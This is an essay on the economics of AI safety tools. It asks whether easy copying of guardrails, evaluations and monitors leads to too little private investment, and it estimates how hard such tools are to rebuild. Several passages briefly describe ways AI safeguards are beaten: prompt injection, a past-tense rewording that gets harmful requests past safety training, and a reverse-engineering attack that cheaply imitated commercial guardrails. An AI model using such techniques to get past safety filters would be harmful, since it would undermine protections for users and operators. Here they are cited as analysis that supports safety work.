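# Does Easy Copying Cause Private Investment in AI Safety Tools to Fall Short?

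## What is the worry about copying, and which tools does it concern?

An AI safety tool is software or a service that tests, filters, monitors or explains an AI system to reduce harm. Start-ups sell such tools, cloud companies add them to larger products, and developers (the companies that train general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) build their own. Some writers on AI policy argue that private firms spend too little inventing these tools because a rival can copy a good one for much less than it cost to create. This is an old argument in the economics of invention. It is easy to confuse with other reasons for low spending, which would remain even if nobody copied the tools.

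The Zurich start-up Lakera illustrates the worry. In August 2023 it released a test version of Lakera Guard, a filter for chatbots, followed by a formal launch that October. The filter mainly targets prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into disregarding its operator's instructions, for instance to make it reveal confidential data. Lakera built the filter on a database of nearly 30 million attack data points (Lakera, 2023). It gathered them from open databases, its own research and Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. By July 2024 Lakera had raised $30 million, and its customers included Dropbox and Citi (Fortune, 2024).

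By then it was competing with Microsoft, which had launched a filter against the same kind of attack in March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). Google's filter, Model Armor, followed on 3 February 2025, the earliest date in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* and about 18 months after Lakera's test version. Model Armor works with any company's models. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists the first 2 million tokens a month (fragments of text about four characters long) as free and each further million at $0.10. A firm that screened a billion tokens a month would pay just under $100.

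None of this shows that Microsoft or Google copied Lakera. Anyone selling chatbots could see that prompt injection was a problem, and a large cloud company might well have built a filter without Lakera's example. Whether they copied Lakera makes little difference to its income, but it matters a good deal for the remedy, because keeping a design secret doesn't protect a company from a rival who has the same idea independently. An investor who has watched these events will still expect something similar to happen to the next filter, and may decide not to fund it.

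### What the tools do, and who buys them

Lakera Guard, Prompt Shields and Model Armor are all guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs and block or flag whatever breaks a policy. Their buyers are mostly downstream firms, which build products or services on a developer's model. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products, of which 12 were commercial or cloud services and five were open source or had an open-source edition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, such filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

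Evaluation tools run tests on an AI system and score the results, usually before a product goes live. One well-known tool is Promptfoo. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo, it said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used the tool. Promptfoo also does some automated red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Other red teaming is a consulting service. *Announcing AI Protection* (Ramamoorthy, 2025) explained that Google sells this service through its security firm Mandiant. Clients of the service pay largely for people who know the latest attacks.

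Monitors watch a system while it runs. Developers use them on their own traffic to find and cut off malicious users. Firms that let AI agents write and change software with little supervision are a newer market. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced a monitor called Watcher for these firms, on the grounds that no human can review every action of several hundred agents. Apollo is also an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests developers' models. Its *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of serious failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions.

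Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, are the furthest from an ordinary software product. The start-up Goodfire works closely with a few partners rather than selling to anyone who wants to buy. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, among these partners. Goodfire reports that it used interpretability to halve one language model's rate of made-up answers. But interpretability was still an uncommon way to check whether a model is safe when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out, and nobody had shown that it could compete with other kinds of evaluation.

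### Arrow's argument

The worry about copying goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow, an economist at the RAND Corporation, treated invention as the production of information and asked whether a competitive market would pay for enough of it.

Research costs money and may fail, but passing on the results often costs almost nothing. Suppose a start-up spends two years discovering which features of a message reveal a prompt injection. Without legal protection, it cannot simply sell that knowledge, because the first buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, ending the start-up's monopoly. It could keep the discovery secret and use it only in its own product, but the inventor may not be the firm best placed to exploit an invention, and a small company with few customers probably isn't.

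Arrow thought patents and similar rights help only partly. Any productive use of information reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs carry knowledge to their new firms. It is also very hard to define in law where one idea stops and a similar one begins.

The buyer also faces a difficulty, which economists now call the disclosure paradox. Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has acquired it for nothing. Secure property rights would remove the problem, since the seller could show the idea and still charge for its use. Where those rights are weak, the buyer has to rely on a rougher guide, such as what similar information has usually been worth.

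Arrow concluded that private firms will invest less in research than is best for society, and that the gap will be widest in basic research, which is useful only as a starting point for other research. By his reasoning, a general theory of why prompt injection works on models would attract even less private money than a filter does.

Copying is only part of Arrow's explanation. Research is also risky, and fully insuring inventors against failure would weaken their will to succeed. In addition, a discovery costs the same to make whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Arrow explored the consequences of this fixed cost in a model without copying. An inventor finds a way to cut the cost of making a product from *c* to *c′* per unit, and charges competing manufacturers a royalty *r* on each unit. The product's price is then *c′* + *r*, which cannot exceed *c* because the manufacturers could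 return to the old method. If the saving is small, the inventor earns the most by taking all of it as royalty, and customers pay what they paid before. If the saving is large, the inventor earns more with a price below *c*, and customers get part of the benefit.

To illustrate the shortfall with invented numbers, suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and the invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 10. The most profitable royalty is 45, which gives a price of 55, sales of 45 units and an income of 2,025. If everyone could use the invention without paying a royalty, the price would fall to 10 and customers would gain 3,250 in total. So if the research cost 2,500, it would be worth doing for society, but no firm would do it, even with perfect protection against copying.

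The example also illustrates a part of Arrow's argument that is often omitted when he is cited on underinvestment. Once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. An effective patent rewards the inventor by keeping some people from using the invention. Arrow wrote that the difficulty of owning knowledge is an advantage once the knowledge exists. Lerner and Stern (2012), in *Introduction to "The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity Revisited"*, describe Arrow's essay as working out the conflict between the high cost of producing knowledge and the low social cost of using it.

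Model Armor, a nearly free chatbot filter, is bad for investors in start-ups like Lakera. But it also lets a small firm with no security budget put a filter in front of its chatbot, which is good for the chatbot's users.

### Copying, harm to outsiders and unknown quality

Some writing on AI safety uses Arrow's argument. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring developers to release small research versions of their models, cites Arrow for the claim that invention is a public good and that private investment in it therefore falls short. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls joint safety research "essentially a public good." At least two things besides copying could cause a shortfall in safety spending, though language like this can make copying seem the only possible cause. A simple way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would change if copying were impossible.

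If firms invest too little because copiers would take their gains, perfect protection against copying would draw in the missing investment, except for the shortfall that Arrow's royalty model describes. Appropriability is economists' term for the degree to which an innovator can keep the gains from its innovation.

Protecting safety tools from copying would not help where the harm is an externality, meaning a cost to people who are not party to the transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim is not the customer of the company that runs the image generator, so the company has a weak commercial reason to buy a better filter, whether or not anyone can copy it. But when an attacker uses prompt injection to get a bank's chatbot to leak the bank's files, the bank itself suffers, and it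 will pay to prevent that. The externality is therefore likely to be much stronger for some safety tools than for others, even among guardrails that work in the same way.

Protection against copying also would not help buyers who cannot tell a good tool from a bad one. The same report finds little evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about theirs. Apollo reported the 93% figure for its own tool, so a buyer who compares it with a competitor's number cannot tell whether the two companies ran comparable tests. If customers pay what an average tool is worth, a company that spends more to make a better one will not recover the extra cost.

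This problem has a different cause from the disclosure paradox, although Arrow's buyer also relies on averages. Arrow's buyer could judge an idea by looking at it, but the seller would then have given the idea away. Anyone could try Lakera Guard for free at its launch without learning how it was built, but a trial cannot show how the filter will handle an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### When is a safety tool a public good?

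A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Some safety knowledge fits this definition. For instance, researchers have found that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Once they published this finding, any developer could test for the weakness, and the researchers had no way to charge for it.

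The seller of a hosted service, by contrast, can cut off anyone who stops paying. Lakera Guard runs on Lakera's own servers, so the filter and the attack database stay with the company. According to *Lakera Guard*, a documentation page from the software group Mozilla.ai, a customer's program sends in a message and gets back a verdict on whether the filter flagged it, with an optional breakdown by type of threat. Google can also count tokens and charge for them. Each check uses some computing power, so serving another user costs a little. Promptfoo offers both an open-source library that anybody can use and paid features for large companies.

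A company that can shut out non-payers can still be copied. Any competitor could read Lakera's launch announcement, which listed the threats that its filter looked for and named some of the customers who wanted one. The competitor could then write its own filter without taking anything from Lakera's servers, and might win a good part of Lakera's market. Some parts of a product are better protected than others. Lakera's attack database, which was growing by more than 100,000 entries a day in 2023, is harder to reproduce from the outside than the filter.

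When a company keeps its method behind a server, other researchers cannot see it or build on it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, accepts this in an essay encouraging people to found safety companies, but argues that the research would otherwise not happen at all. That holds only if the companies bring new people and money into the field, which the essay openly assumes. If they mostly hire researchers who would otherwise have published the same work from a university or a non-profit, the secrecy only deprives others of work they could have used.

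## When does copying lower investment, and when does it not?

Copying reduces a seller's income. Whether it also stops the seller from investing depends on how soon the copy appears and how much income the seller keeps afterward. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate both factors.

Suppose, ignoring interest, that a safety tool costs 10 to develop. It gives its users benefits worth 6 a year for five years, then becomes obsolete. The seller earns 3 a year while it has no competitor. Once a rival releases a copy, which costs the rival nothing, the price collapses and the seller earns nothing more.

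Over five years society gains benefits worth 30, three times what the tool cost. The seller's income depends on its lead time, the time between launch and the first working copy. Earning 3 a year, the seller needs a lead time of about 3.3 years to recover the 10 it spent. If a copy arrives after one year, the seller will earn 3 and lose 7. An investor who foresees this will not fund the tool, so nobody will get it.

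This is underinvestment by two benchmarks. Society would be better off with the tool, and so would the industry as a whole, because a seller with no copier would earn 15. If the tool cost 20, not building it would be underinvestment only by the first benchmark. The tool would still be worth building for society, but no firm would build it even if copying were impossible, as in Arrow's royalty model.

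In the standard theory, copying stops an invention only if development is expensive relative to the market and copying is so cheap and fast that competition soon pushes the price down to the cost of serving one more customer. *Competition and Innovation* (Boldrin, Correa Allamand and colleagues, 2011) sets out this theory in order to attack it. Boldrin and his colleagues are committed opponents of patents, but defenders of patents could accept this part of the paper. The example meets both conditions. If the tool cost 2 to develop instead of 10, the first year's income would cover that cost, and the copy would not stop the tool from being developed.

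### What the seller keeps after the copy arrives

The result depends heavily on the assumption that income drops to zero once the copy arrives. If the copy still arrives at the end of year one but the seller keeps earning 1.8 a year afterwards, it earns 3 in the first year and 7.2 over the next four. The total is 10.2, so the seller builds the tool.

A seller with a lead time of *L* years that keeps *k* a year afterwards breaks even when 3*L* + *k*(5 − *L*) = 10. It has to keep 1.75 a year if its lead time is one year, 1.33 if it is two years, and 0.5 if it is three.

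Customers may keep paying for a tool when they could get a copy because they have built it into their own software or rely on the seller's support staff. The seller may also have data that the copier lacks. These are complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the idea itself to profit from an innovation. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) summarises the economist David Teece's 1986 argument that an innovation's private value often depends heavily on the capabilities of the firm that exploits it.

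By Teece's argument, a seller is at a disadvantage when a rival owns those assets. A cloud company that releases a filter already has customers to offer it to. Against that rival, a start-up might keep 0.5 a year instead of 1.8 and earn only 5 in all, so it would not build the tool. But the cloud company could afford to develop a filter, and it would probably keep most of its own customers if somebody copied it. In that case the cloud company pays for the research instead of the start-up, and copying may not reduce how much research gets done.

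### Copiers that have to do research

The example is also unrealistic in treating copying as free. Someone, usually a researcher, has to work out why a method succeeds and adapt it to another product. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked American research executives how firms learn about a rival's technology. The executives rated independent research as the most effective way, ahead of licensing the technology, taking the product apart and hiring the rival's staff.

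In Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's model, a firm has to do its own research before it can absorb knowledge from outside. A spillover is a benefit from one firm's research that others receive without paying for it. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers* (Levin and Reiss, 1989) points out that larger spillovers can lead firms in this model to do more research.

Suppose a copier needs a research team costing 4 to understand the tool. This cost will deter some potential copiers, which gives the original seller a longer lead. If one copies the tool anyway, the industry spends 14 on research instead of 10, but the extra 4 doesn't help the original seller recover its 10. An industry can therefore spend heavily on research and still have few firms willing to develop a tool first.

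Levin and Reiss separate how much knowledge leaks between firms from how useful that knowledge is. In their model, estimated on data from American manufacturing, research spending as a share of sales falls when more knowledge leaks. It rises when the leaked knowledge is more useful, because better outside knowledge makes a firm's own research more productive.

### When each tool builds on the last

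Bessen and Maskin (2000) argue in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* that copying can even make the original inventor richer. In their model, each invention builds on the one before, and only firms that sell the current generation can develop the next. Firms also try different approaches, so two firms are more likely than one to find the next invention. A copier reduces the inventor's current income but may later make a discovery that both firms profit from.

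Extending the running example shows this. Suppose the seller can try to improve the tool at a cost of 2 per attempt, with a two-in-three chance of success. Each success makes a further improvement possible, and the series ends at the first failure. A seller without competitors would earn 15 from each improvement, as it would from the original tool. Its expected profit from each attempt is therefore (2/3 × 15) − 2 = 8. It will make three attempts on average, so the series is worth 24.

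If a rival copies the original tool and makes its own attempts at the same cost and chance of success, the series ends only when both firms fail in the same round, which happens one time in nine. If both firms sell every improvement, whoever finds it, and competition leaves each with 7 per improvement, a round is worth only (8/9 × 7) − 2 ≈ 4.2 to the original seller. But there are nine rounds on average, so the series is worth 38. The seller loses 4.8 on the original tool because of the copy and gains 14 on the improvements. Expected research spending on improvements rises from 6 to 36.

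Different assumptions can easily reverse this result. If each attempt has only a one-in-two chance of success, the series is worth 11 to the seller alone and 13 with a rival, and that gain of 2 does not make up for the 4.8. Stronger price competition can also reverse the result. Even if the chance of success is two in three, the seller is worse off with a rival when each firm earns less than about 5.9 from an improvement. So the argument is most plausible where firms have different ideas, improvements are cheap and likely to succeed, and competitors can still make a profit.

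Some firms have acted as if they could gain from letting others build on their inventions. Western Electric, which handled the licences for Bell Laboratories' transistor patents, offered them to any firm from 1953 for a 2% royalty. One of its executives later explained that the company could not make all the technical contributions itself. Bessen and Maskin also examined the histories of 23 major products, from the transistor to the zipper. Innovations came at a rate of 0.39 a year while the first seller had the market more or less to itself, and about 0.6 a year during and just after the period when most competitors entered. This may be because firms entered when there was most left to invent. Bessen and Maskin tried to correct for this and still found a link between entry and innovation, but their correction assumes that an industry's average number of firms does not depend on how much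 there is to invent.

### Spending to take income from others

Firms can also spend too much on research. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer pointed out that a person who learns something early can profit from it at other people's expense, even if the knowledge is of little or no use to society. He gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to stage. Knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which is not enough to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, will share the cost and hold the race.

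Inventors can make this kind of profit too. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, largely without success. He could instead have speculated on the price of cotton land before other people understood how his machine would affect it. Hirshleifer concluded that such profits might be more than enough to reward an inventor, or far too little, because they don't necessarily depend on how useful the invention is.

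Taking customers from a competitor also mostly shifts income rather than creating it. Suppose a second firm spends 10 on its own safety tool, which copies nothing and raises users' benefits from 6 a year to 6.2. It launches after a year and takes all of the first seller's income of 3 a year. Over the remaining four years it earns 12, for a profit of 2. Society has spent 10 to give users an extra 0.8 in total. The industry's total income is still 15, so its joint profit falls by 10. This is too much investment by either benchmark, and a ban on copying would not have prevented it.

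### How much a copy costs

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first measurements of the cost of copying. Their study, which Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what copying would take.

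On average, a copy cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long. If the original took two years to develop, a copier that began on launch day would need about 17 months. But for about half of the products, the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovating firm had know-how that its rivals lacked.

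These differences could determine whether a firm builds the tool in the running example. Suppose a copier can enter after a year and split the income of 3 a year equally with the original seller. The copier would earn 6 over the remaining four years. If a copy costs 65% as much as the original, or 6.5, the copier stays out and the original seller earns 15. If a copy costs 40% as much, or 4, the copier enters and the original seller earns only 9. Because the tool costs 10 to build, a firm that expects this won't build it.

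Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by 11% at the median, with figures of about 30% for drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery.

All 48 products had reached the market, so the sample leaves out any that firms abandoned because copying looked too easy. The average cost of copying in this study is therefore probably higher than it would be for all the products firms considered.

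Levin and colleagues covered more industries in the Yale survey, which collected answers from 650 executives in 130 lines of manufacturing. In 67 of 127 industries, executives usually said that copying a typical unpatented new product would cost half the original research budget or less. In 85 of 129 industries, they usually said it would take a year or less. Copying a major innovation usually took longer, one to three years, and executives thought that only three to five firms could do it.

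A year is much less than the 3.3 years that the seller in the example needs if a copy wipes out its income. These industries still did research, which suggests that firms usually keep some income after a copy arrives.

### What protects a firm's income

In the 1983 Yale survey, executives also rated ways of protecting the gains from an innovation on a scale from 1 to 7. In 1994 Cohen and colleagues ran a similar survey from Carnegie Mellon University and received answers from 1,478 research laboratories. They asked for a more concrete measure, the percentage of a laboratory's innovations that each method had effectively protected over the previous three years. The table gives the results for new products.

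| Method of protection | Levin and colleagues: average rating | Cohen and colleagues: share of innovations protected | Share among computer makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 53% | 61% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 43% | 40% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 51% | 44% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 35% | 41% |

Being first and serving customers well helped most firms profit from their innovations more than patents did. Lead time could be valuable even where copying was quick. In the Yale survey, executives' ratings of lead time were almost unrelated to how long copying took in their industry. Cohen and colleagues found that industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on their sales, service and manufacturing capabilities, and they saw this finding as confirming Teece's argument.

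Secrecy became much more important between the surveys. Among the 33 industries that could be compared, it ranked as one of the top two methods for protecting products in none in the earlier survey and in 24 in the later one. The researchers did not know why, but they noted that firms had also become more worried about how much a patent application discloses.

Neither ranking shows whether better protection leads to more research. Levin and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to find out by comparing industries. No single measure of protection explained research spending as a share of sales, but industries with at least one effective method of protection introduced new products and processes faster. Levin and colleagues suggest that good protection may discourage research aimed at copying while encouraging original research. Total spending could then stay the same, or even fall, while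 innovation speeds up.

*R&D and the patent premium* (Arora, Ceccagnoli and Cohen, 2008) found a clearer effect on individual firms. It used the Carnegie Mellon data to estimate how much a patent adds to an innovation's value after subtracting the patent's costs, including losses from disclosure. Patenting the average innovation would have reduced its value by 40%. But firms patent selectively, and patenting raised the value of the innovations they chose to patent by almost 50%. Removing that gain would cut research spending by about 31%. Raising the value of patented innovations by 10% of their unpatented value would increase spending by 6.6%. These estimates come from a model that leaves out competitors' responses, so the effect on a whole industry could be quite different.

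### Returns to society and to the firm

If firms kept the full value of their research, an investment would bring the same return to the firm as to society. Several studies have compared these returns. Mansfield and his colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations, counting customers' savings as well as profits and allowing for losses on the products the innovations displaced. The US National Science Foundation then commissioned two consulting firms, Nathan Associates and Foster Associates, to repeat the study on 20 innovations each.

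| Study of particular innovations | Median return to society | Median return to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and co-workers | 56% | 25% |
| Nathan Associates | 70% | 36% |
| Foster Associates | 99% | 24% |

The samples are small, and Mansfield himself thought such studies were a weak basis for policy. The studies also cannot separate useful knowledge that reaches other firms from customers that one firm takes from another.

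Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefits of shared knowledge from the losses caused by competition. They used firms' patents to judge which firms worked on similar technology, and firms' sales to judge which ones competed for the same customers. A chemical company and a drug company, for example, might use similar technology but sell to different customers. To isolate the effects of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives for it. They found that the benefits of shared knowledge were much larger than the losses from competition, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. So among these firms, underinvestment outweighed the overspending that Hirshleifer's argument suggests. Smaller firms produced lower returns for society because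 more of them worked in technological niches.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample to 1,985 American firms. They estimated that an additional dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm. The ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four.

In the same study, when research by firms working on similar technology was 10% higher, a firm's own research spending relative to its sales was 12.5% higher. For research by direct competitors, the figure was 5.4%. If firms mostly waited to copy, one would expect them to spend less when others did more research. However, the pattern might only mean that good opportunities lead every firm in a field to spend more at the same time.

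All of this is good evidence that firms in general invest less in research than would be best for society, but weaker evidence that copying is the reason. In the running example, a seller whom nobody copies still earns only 15 from a tool worth 30 to its users. And when a chemical company's discovery helps a drug company, the chemical company may not lose any sales, but it has no reason to count the drug company's gain when it decides how much to spend.

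### From factories to software

These surveys covered manufacturers, and the Carnegie Mellon survey's sample of computer makers consisted of only 25 hardware laboratories. Mansfield's measure of the cost of copying includes building a plant and starting production. Software needs no factory, so Mansfield's 65% estimate is probably too high for a program whose workings anybody can inspect.

Customers of a filter that runs on the seller's own servers see only its verdicts, so a competitor can't take it apart as it could a machine it had bought. In this respect the filter is more like a manufacturing process than a manufactured product. Executives in the Yale survey rated secrecy at 4.3 for protecting processes, compared with 3.6 for products.

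The surveys are also weak evidence about start-ups. The Yale survey included only companies with publicly traded securities, and the Carnegie Mellon analysis left out the smallest firms. Levin and colleagues thought that patents might matter more to start-ups, because they often cannot afford the sales and service operations that protect larger firms. Start-ups are also the firms most likely to keep less than the 1.75 a year that the seller in the example needs.

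In the 1980s, American courts extended patents to many software ideas, which created something like an experiment. Before that, copyright stopped competitors from copying a program directly but not from using its ideas. If copying had been holding back investment, research spending should have jumped at the firms that obtained the new patents. Bessen and Maskin found no increase of even 10% relative to sales, and research spending in their industries fell compared with manufacturing as a whole.

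One weakness of the test is that the firms with the most software patents in 1995 mainly made hardware and telecommunications equipment. IBM and AT&T were at the top, and Microsoft was only 24th. Another is that customers were moving from mainframes to smaller computers in this period, which hurt some of the largest firms. But small and new firms, checked separately, showed no increase either.

Another study suggests the opposite. In the early 1990s, copyright protection for software weakened, and some software companies began to rely more on patents. According to Arora and colleagues, Josh Lerner and Feng Zhu found in 2007 that this shift was associated with higher research spending. The two studies leave it unclear whether stronger legal protection increases research on software. The break-even calculation applies to software as well as machines, but for software its figures have to come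 from the software market.

### What to expect if copying is the cause

If copying explains why private spending on AI safety tools is below the level that would be best for society, we should see investors put less money into the tools that are easiest to copy. The tools compared should have similar demand, because investors also avoid tools that few people want to buy. Suppose an open-source evaluation tool and a hosted monitor that is harder to copy have similar demand. If the evaluation tool raised as much money as the monitor, that would be evidence against the copying explanation.

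If copying lowers investment, sellers should also earn little once copies appear. A seller whose income was already low before it had competitors probably has a different problem, such as customers who don't bear the harm or can't tell whether the tool works. A seller that still earns well after several competitors arrive is like the one that keeps 1.8 a year, and copies have not removed its reason to invest. A fall in income when a competitor arrives would fit the copying explanation, but the competitor may have had the same idea independently.

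Firms that fear copying are likely to keep their methods on their own servers, publish little about them and try to stop departing employees from taking them to competitors. For guardrails, such secrecy is only weak evidence that a firm fears copying, because the firm also has a security reason to hide how its filter works: attackers could use the information to get past it. Giving code away is stronger evidence that a firm does not fear copying, since it presumably expects to make money from something a copier cannot take, such as support or data.

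Finally, if copying lowers investment, stronger protection should raise spending. This is the most direct test, but it requires a change in protection that affects some tools and not others, and courts and legislatures rarely make one. The effect may also be hard to detect among the other changes in a fast-growing market, since Arora and colleagues' estimate for a modest improvement in patents is only 6.6%. And if safety tools build on one another in the way Bessen and Maskin describe, stronger protection could reduce spending even though competitors are copying.

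## How hard is it to copy an AI safety tool?

A guardrail is fairly easy to copy. A rival can read how a large company built its filter, download a comparable one for free and adapt it. The rival will have more trouble getting what a seller gains by running the filter for customers, such as records of new attacks and a reputation for catching them.

### Rebuilding a guardrail part by part

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is one of the fullest public accounts of how to build safety filters. Developers seldom publish how long each step took, so any estimate of the time is rough.

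A guardrail starts with a written policy that defines what to block. Alibaba's policy is public and has nine categories, including violence, self-harm and attempts to override a model's instructions. A seller can keep its policy private, but a rival can find plenty of others. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 filters, uses 11 categories of harm drawn from a European code of practice and a review of published lists. Adapting a general policy probably takes days. A policy for a particular bank takes longer because someone has to settle the doubtful cases with the bank. But the bank can then give the same policy to another supplier.

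The training examples take the most work. Each is a message or reply labelled, for example, "safe" or "unsafe". The Qwen Team assembled more than 1.19 million of them, some from people and some from language models, which wrote new requests based on samples from each category. The team also paired harmful requests with harmless ones in similar wording, so that the filter would not learn to block harmless requests because of a particular verb. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes agreed closely with human labels on a small set.

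A rival cannot see a seller's private training examples, but it may not need them. *TRACE* (2026) lists filters trained on between 10,500 examples, for Google's ShieldGemma, and 2.8 million. *Opir* (2026) describes PolyGuardMix, a training set with 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Developers also use each other's models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis-Guard is a retrained version of Meta's Llama Guard, and the team behind the filter WildGuard used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label some of its examples.

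A filter for a narrow policy needs far fewer training examples. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) trained filters for four specific rules, such as never revealing an employee's location, on 1,000 machine-made examples each. One AI model wrote borderline cases, another argued for the proposed label, and two AI judges had to agree before a case went into the training set. On test cases that people had prepared, an open model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was right 48% to 60% of the time before this training and 85% to 93% afterwards. The trained model beat OpenAI's free filter gpt-oss-safeguard on all four rules.

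Mazza and Levi work for a vendor, Plurai, and their test sets had at most 200 such cases per rule. On three of the four rules, their trained model did no better than GPT-5-mini, which generated the examples. So the method mainly transfers an ability GPT-5-mini already had to a model that is cheaper to run. A copier would still get most of what it wants. The code is public, and a rival could probably produce a similar training set in days.

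The classifier is usually a small open model that the builder trains further. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA made *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) by adding a small set of weights to Google's Gemma 3 and training only those. A rival can download the same starting models and should be able to train them in days or weeks, including failed attempts. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues report that they closely imitated the guardrails of three commercial chatbots from their visible behaviour, for less than $85 in access fees.

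Next, the builder sets a threshold, the score above which the filter treats a message as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless messages. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) notes that some filters give only a yes or no, although the acceptable level of risk varies by application. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose setting. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the strict one caught 94.9% of harmful requests and the loose one 82.3%.

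A rival cannot see a seller's threshold, but it can choose its own in an afternoon by running the filter on examples held out of training. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for models that handle both images and text, set its threshold this way. Finding examples that resemble a customer's real traffic is harder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for Anthropic's filters on a collection of chatbot conversations, then ran the finished system silently on Anthropic's own traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. On a million exchanges a day, that would mean 500 interruptions instead of 3,800. A start-up without customers cannot make this check because it has no traffic.

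Finally, the filter has to connect to the customer's system, which is simple for a hosted filter. Waibl and colleagues ran all 33 filters through a single testing program, so replacing one with another is not technically hard. A large customer may still need months to review the filter's security and tune it to its own rules.

*PGuard* distinguishes external guardrails, which read text, from native ones, which use the protected model's internal calculations. An outside company cannot build a native guardrail for a closed model such as Claude unless the developer gives it access to those calculations.

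### How good are the free substitutes?

Waibl and colleagues tested filters on 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests. The table shows the results for Lakera Guard, a hosted product from a start-up, and for free filters from five large companies.

| Filter | Supplier | How customers get it | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Alibaba, 2025 | Free download | 94.9% | 0.0% |
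| Lakera Guard, default setting | Lakera | Hosted, with a free tier | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI, 2025 | Free download | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA, 2025 | Free download | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI | Hosted, free | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta, 2025 | Free download | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google, 2024 | Free download | 18.3% | 0.0% |

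The best free filter caught more than Lakera Guard and raised no false alarms. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught 92.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lakera, which designed its product mainly to stop prompt injection and might get fewer false alarms with another setting. It is also unfair to Google, because ShieldGemma has larger versions. The test left out borderline requests, so all of these filters would probably do worse on real traffic.

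The developers' own comparisons need more caution. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest filter an average score of 90.0 on seven English tests of harmful requests, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. The scores combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But the report counts the better of the filter's strict and loose settings on each test, and a customer cannot know in advance which will be better. Using either setting on all seven tests gives an average of about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's.

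Licences differ too. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under Apache 2.0, which lets other companies change it and sell the result. Google released ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, under its own terms on 12 March 2025, according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 filter derives from Gemma, so NVIDIA attaches Google's terms and Google's list of prohibited uses to it. A start-up that wants to resell a free filter would therefore have the most freedom with Alibaba's.

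A customer may not need a specialised filter. Waibl and colleagues also gave general models a short instruction to classify each request as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones, and Qwen3Guard's lead over it was not statistically significant. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests filters on several kinds of media, two of the top three were general models with no guardrail training. Specialised filters were still typically about five times faster at this kind of filtering in Waibl and colleagues' test, which matters when a check delays every reply.

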